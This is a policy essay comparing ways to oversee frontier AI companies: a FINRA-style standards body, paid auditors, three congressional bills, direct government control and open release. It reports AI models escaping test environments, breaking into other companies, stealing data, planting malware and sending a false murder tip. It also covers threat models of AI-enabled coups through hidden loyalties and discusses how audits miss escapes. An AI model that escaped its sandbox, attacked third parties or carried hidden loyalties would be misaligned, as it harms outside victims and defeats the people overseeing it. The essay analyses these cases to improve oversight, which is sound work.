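Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In the 1990s companies could generally sell abroad only products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tried a million a second would try them all in less than 13 days, and each extra bit would double the time.

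In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, free software that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case. The export rules didn't cover books, so supporters printed PGP's code as a book, and people abroad scanned it into their computers. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that would have let officials with legal authority obtain the key to a conversation. Few people wanted to buy it, and in 1994 a researcher, Matt Blaze, found a way to bypass this access.

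The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The restrictions had some effect on large companies that needed to sell abroad, and as a result many foreign customers had weaker protection for years. They didn't keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it, because the mathematics was public and the software was free to copy. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick some websites into using the old, weak keys that the restrictions had left behind.

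Trying to restrict a model's weights after someone has published them is much like trying to restrict PGP. But a developer can switch off a proprietary model, which nobody could have done with PGP. Anthropic did this with two models under the export controls of June 2026.

### Where AI fits

Training an AI model resembles nuclear fission in that it needs scarce physical resources. Outsiders can count the chips and large data centres involved and, if necessary, stop the training. Once someone has copied the model, it is more like encryption, and outsiders have almost nothing left to count or stop. The most effective controls will therefore be those applied before training finishes.

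Where control worked, somebody other than the developer also had power over the work. Inspectors tracked nuclear material, a regulator could shut down the plants run by INPO's members, and biologists depended on a public agency for money. The accord that the leading AI companies signed in September 2026 provides for outside auditors but gives them no comparable power.

| Technology | Scarce ingredient | Ease of copying | Main owners | Visibility from outside | Reward for being first |
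|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic fusion | Tritium and powerful magnets | Hard | Governments, then companies as well | High, since 1958 | Modest while success seems distant |
| Inertial fusion | Powerful lasers | Hard for machines, easier for weapons knowledge | Mostly governments | Buildings visible, much of the research secret | Military advantage |
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Hard, even with a stolen design | Governments | Fairly high, except at secret sites | Very large |
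| American nuclear power plants | Uranium fuel | Hard | Electricity companies | High | Small |
| Recombinant DNA in 1975 | None, but few skilled laboratories | Easy, because bacteria multiply | Mostly universities | Low until publication | Mainly scientific credit |
| Strong encryption | None | Very easy | Companies, academics and individuals | Very low | Modest |
| Frontier AI | Advanced chips, mainly for training | Very easy for weights, months of work without them | A few companies | Data centres visible, unreleased models hidden | Very large, or so the companies believe |

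## Who else could hold the companies to account

Controls on older dangerous technologies worked best when somebody other than the developer had power over the work. For frontier AI, that could be an industry body, an independent auditor, a regulator or the government itself. Some people would rather publish the models, so that no small group controls them. Any of these could also fail, so distrusting the companies is a reason to prefer an alternative only if it would detect or stop more problems than the companies do by themselves.

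### A standards body that the industry pays for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. AI companies would fund it, independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board, and it would answer to the US government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). At first, companies would volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. The testers would look for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, all models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

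Hassabis took the idea from FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals and monitors the markets for manipulation.

FINRA is private, but its power comes from federal law. A firm that trades shares for the public generally has to register with the SEC, the federal financial regulator, and join FINRA. If FINRA expels the firm, or the firm resigns over a ruling it dislikes, the firm can no longer do that business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its punishments.

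If an AI body modelled on FINRA were purely voluntary, a company whose model failed its tests could leave and release the model anyway. Hassabis expects companies to value the prestige of having a model important enough to test. That might persuade them to join, but it won't do much to restrain a company whose model has just failed. A voluntary body might also face lawsuits under competition law, because rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. FINRA's rules have some protection from such lawsuits because the SEC supervises them.

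Legal backing doesn't guarantee strict enforcement. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that a former head of enforcement at FINRA thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that deserved it. Suppose compliance costs a company $20 million a year, and without it the company has a 1 in 4 chance each year of a $10 million fine. Breaking the rules would cost an average of $2.5 million a year, and compliance would be cheaper only if the fine were above $80 million.

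OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight but then planned to go ahead by themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* confirms that the plan involves no government oversight and reports that the companies hope to launch the body at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The companies have therefore copied FINRA but left out the government oversight that makes brokers obey it.

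The government could oversee a self-regulating body for AI companies. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a similar proposal that reached the White House in July with help from the Treasury Secretary. The SEC knows little about testing AI, though, so Congress might prefer to give another agency the same authority.

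Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, understands the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants a precise plan for making it mandatory. Without such a plan, the body could delay regulation by giving politicians a reason to wait. A plan would let it use the voluntary period to develop tests and hire staff, so that a regulator wouldn't have to start from scratch.

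### Auditors and who pays them

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that licensed organisations outside the companies should check their safety. Freedman runs a group that promotes this idea, but one of their examples is strong regardless of who presents it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three other companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another, and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic told the public, but if it hadn't, no independent institution would have been in a position to find out.

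An auditor who read only Anthropic's policies would have missed these break-ins. To find them, an auditor needs records of what the models did, including models the company never releases, and the freedom to choose which records to examine. Even then, spot checks aren't enough. If a company runs 50,000 tests a year and models escape during five of them, an auditor who examines 500 tests at random has about a 5% chance of seeing an escape. The auditor would have to use software to search all the records, review every serious alert, and talk to staff who saw something odd.

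Evaluating an AI company is expensive, and the company itself is the obvious one to pay. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a draft law Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This would rule out a bonus for a good report, but a company that also chooses its evaluator could still hire a more lenient one the next year. For example, an evaluator that hopes to keep a $5 million annual contract for ten years could lose $50 million by being strict.

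The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested how much it matters who hires and pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. False reports that a factory was within the limits fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

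A government could do the same for AI by charging every frontier developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging a model, so the improvement might be smaller. There are also few qualified auditors. Musk has suggested that the leading companies, including Chinese ones, test one another's models, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Rivals have the right skills and no wish to flatter one another, but they could profit by failing a competitor's model or learning how it works.

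Even an honest auditor may have no effect. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. They need agreed ways of measuring risk, someone outside the company to report failures to, and a rule requiring the company to fix them. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord lack this support, and Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalty for missing the deadline to hire them.

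OpenAI's position on compulsory audits is unclear. In September it backed a federal bill that would require outside evaluators. But Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had accused it of trying to weaken or defeat compulsory audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can sincerely prefer one national rule to many state ones, but it also gains time if it blocks a state law that could pass soon while supporting a federal one that may never pass.

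### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written three serious bills on frontier AI, but none is law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
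|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order to halt |
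| Liability | Nothing as far-reaching as SAFE AI | Nothing as far-reaching as SAFE AI | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against others |
| Stage and timing | Revised version of a July bill | Announced on 3 December | Draft for discussion; emergency powers apply almost at once, most other rules after 18 months |

The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing a model. Normally a company can release a model unless the government finds a reason to stop it, so a slow or understaffed regulator lets models through. With approval required, slow reviews would delay releases instead. This is safer, but it gives officials more power over companies and makes mistakes more harmful to users who are waiting for a useful product.

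Approval before release wouldn't by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that carried out most of it. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to preventing such an attack, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. OpenAI's model escaped even earlier, during training and testing, but evaluators already working on site would have had a better chance of learning about the escape. The act's liability rule might also have let Hugging Face recover its losses from OpenAI.

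The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

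The act's weakness is that most of its rules wouldn't apply until 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it on the day the draft came out, they would have applied from June 2028. Eighteen months before the draft, OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-5. The Commerce Secretary could use the emergency power during the wait, but may not know when to use it without evaluators in place.

The act's chances are also uncertain. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Jay Obernolte, also a Republican, led the original FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He hasn't formally joined Trahan's revised version.

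Anthropic's own draft would have been much weaker than any of these bills. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might have made a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. In July Amodei had called for a federal agency that could block a release immediately, like the aviation regulator (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

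A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders, which they have good reason to fear after the export controls of June 2026. But an official who must show a disaster is imminent will usually have to wait until it is nearly too late. The break-in at Hugging Face did little damage, so an official reading the warnings in May or June would have struggled to prove a $1 billion risk.

Any regulator would also need experts and some independence from politics. Kahn reports that the director of CAISI, the government's testing centre, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. A rule against hiring people from AI companies would exclude many of those who know how to test a frontier model.

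### Putting the government in charge

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues on security grounds for a much larger government role. Federal agencies would rank models by how dangerous they are, much as they already rank nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each rank. Examiners would work inside the companies, similar to the Pentagon staff stationed in contractors' weapons factories, who can watch the work before anything goes wrong.

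The government also has secret intelligence about spies, which no company can match, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

The Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk is a warning about the same arrangement. Anthropic had refused to allow every lawful use of its models because it didn't want them used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose their targets without human involvement. Senator Schiff told The Verge (2026) that the Pentagon's response was a "hostile, dictatorial kind of an act".

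The Pentagon had a reasonable point about who should decide, since soldiers can't depend on a tool if its supplier can veto a lawful operation, and nobody elected Anthropic's executives to set military policy. But a promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does. According to The Hill's *Schiff stepping into fight over AI guardrails for military* (2026), Schiff began drafting limits on both uses that month, which suggests he thought existing law allowed too much.

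The punishment is more worrying than the original demand. The Pentagon could have bought its AI from another company. Instead, it used a power meant for protecting national security to punish a supplier that had refused its terms. An official who could withhold approval for a model could apply even more pressure. Schiff's own MONITOR Act would give a regulator that power, so it matters whether the regulator must publish its tests, give reasons for a refusal and defend them in court.

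*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines a more extreme danger, that people could use AI to seize a country. People who want to do this have always needed help from many others, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet leaders tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but the attempt collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Whoever controlled AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would no longer need their cooperation.

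Davidson and colleagues describe three ways someone could use AI to take over a country. A head of state or of a company could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to one person. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it served them even after the army or the government began using it. Or a small group could have sole use of AI systems whose abilities, such as planning and hacking, nobody else could match. This is a forecast, and no one has yet taken over a country this way. But the leaders of AI companies already have sole use of their strongest models for months at a time.

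If control of advanced AI moved from a company to the government, the government could abuse it instead, perhaps more easily, because the company could no longer refuse. Davidson and colleagues favour spreading access and oversight among several parties. If a company, a regulator and an outside auditor can all inspect a model, anyone who wanted to make it secretly loyal to a person or group would have to deceive all three.

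### Publishing the models

The most radical way to spread access is to give everyone the weights. Howard (2023), an AI researcher and teacher, makes the best-known case for this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argues that a powerful model is a general tool, like a computer, and that nobody can make it incapable of harm. A government that insists on safety must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a limited service. People inside the company would still have the full model, which would give them a huge advantage over everyone else and help them build the next model faster. Ambitious people would then try to steal the model, or to get jobs at the company or the agency that licenses it.

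Howard would regulate the use of AI models but not their development. Governments would protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories and require anyone who connects AI to them to disclose it. With open models, many experts could look for dangers and build defences, instead of a few company employees.

Events have supported part of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic do use private models to get further ahead, and safeguards can hinder defenders. According to a *Fortune* report that Kahn lists, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model while fighting off OpenAI's agents because American models' guardrails had hindered its response.

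Other parts of Howard's argument have held up badly. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does no harm until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company while the model was still being developed. Howard could answer that running a hacking test is a kind of use, but then governments would have to regulate what happens inside AI companies after all. He also expected volunteers to be able to train large models together on their home computers, but today's strongest open models come from companies with large data centres.

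The usual reply to Howard is that a regulator can later approve a safe model it wrongly held back, but can't recall the copies of a dangerous one it wrongly allowed to be released. Howard thinks restrictions could be just as permanent, because a company or agency that gained enough power could stop anyone from taking that power away. The two sides therefore disagree largely about which irreversible mistake is more likely.

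Both sides of the debate over open models have powerful supporters. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, argued for open-source AI that no single country dominates, Kahn reports. China also benefits when the rest of the world builds on Chinese models. The same month, Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models could have dangerous biological and nuclear abilities that no government could control, though he expects private models to pose dangers too. His employer, Google, sells private models, so he also has a commercial interest.

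Publishing a model's weights would spread power less evenly than Howard hoped, because running the model takes chips. An organisation with a million chips can run about a thousand times as many copies as one with a thousand chips. The case for release is also much stronger for hacking skills than for biological ones, because defenders can use hacking skills too.

### The same escape under each arrangement

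Suppose a company's staff discover on a Monday that an unreleased model broke out of a test over the weekend and entered another firm's server. Nobody is hurt. The company had planned to release the model in three months.

| Arrangement | Who else would know, and when | Who could order a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy and the White House accord | The White House's AI task force, when the company reports it | The company |
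| Voluntary industry body | Its testers, perhaps two months later, if the company submits the model and tells them | The company |
| Industry body with legal force like FINRA's | The body and its government supervisor, by whatever deadline the rules set | The company; the body could bar the model from sale |
| Auditor who visits once a year | The auditor, up to a year later | The company |
| Auditor who works inside the company | The auditor, probably within days | The company, under pressure from its board |
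| FRONTIER Act | An independent verifier and the Commerce Department, once the company reports it | The company; the government, if it judges the model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The same, at the latest when the company seeks approval | The company; the government could refuse the release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators, possibly the same day | The company or the Commerce Secretary |
| Direct government control | Officials, possibly the same day; the public perhaps never | Officials |
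| Open release | Nobody, unless the company publishes the incident | The company before release, nobody afterwards |

After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, the task force told companies that reporting such incidents is "not optional", according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). But the accord is voluntary, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that didn't report one.

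Blocking the model's sale in three months would not stop a test that is still running on Monday. Someone needs the power to stop work inside the company, and needs to learn of the escape early enough for stopping to help. Of the arrangements in the table, only the SAFE AI Act and direct government control clearly give an outsider both that power and timely notice. Under direct control, though, the official who could stop the test might also have ordered it and want it to continue.

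Being told quickly isn't enough either. OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June but let the work continue, and an evaluator working alongside them could have made the same mistake. A government evaluator would at least have had no product to launch, and could have raised the question with someone outside OpenAI.

Nearly every arrangement works less well if the company hasn't noticed the escape, because most rely on the company to report it. Anthropic's three break-ins would have been exposed sooner only if an outsider had searched the company's records independently or the victims had raised the alarm. Victims can do that without the developer's permission, but they may not know who was responsible, as Hugging Face didn't in July.
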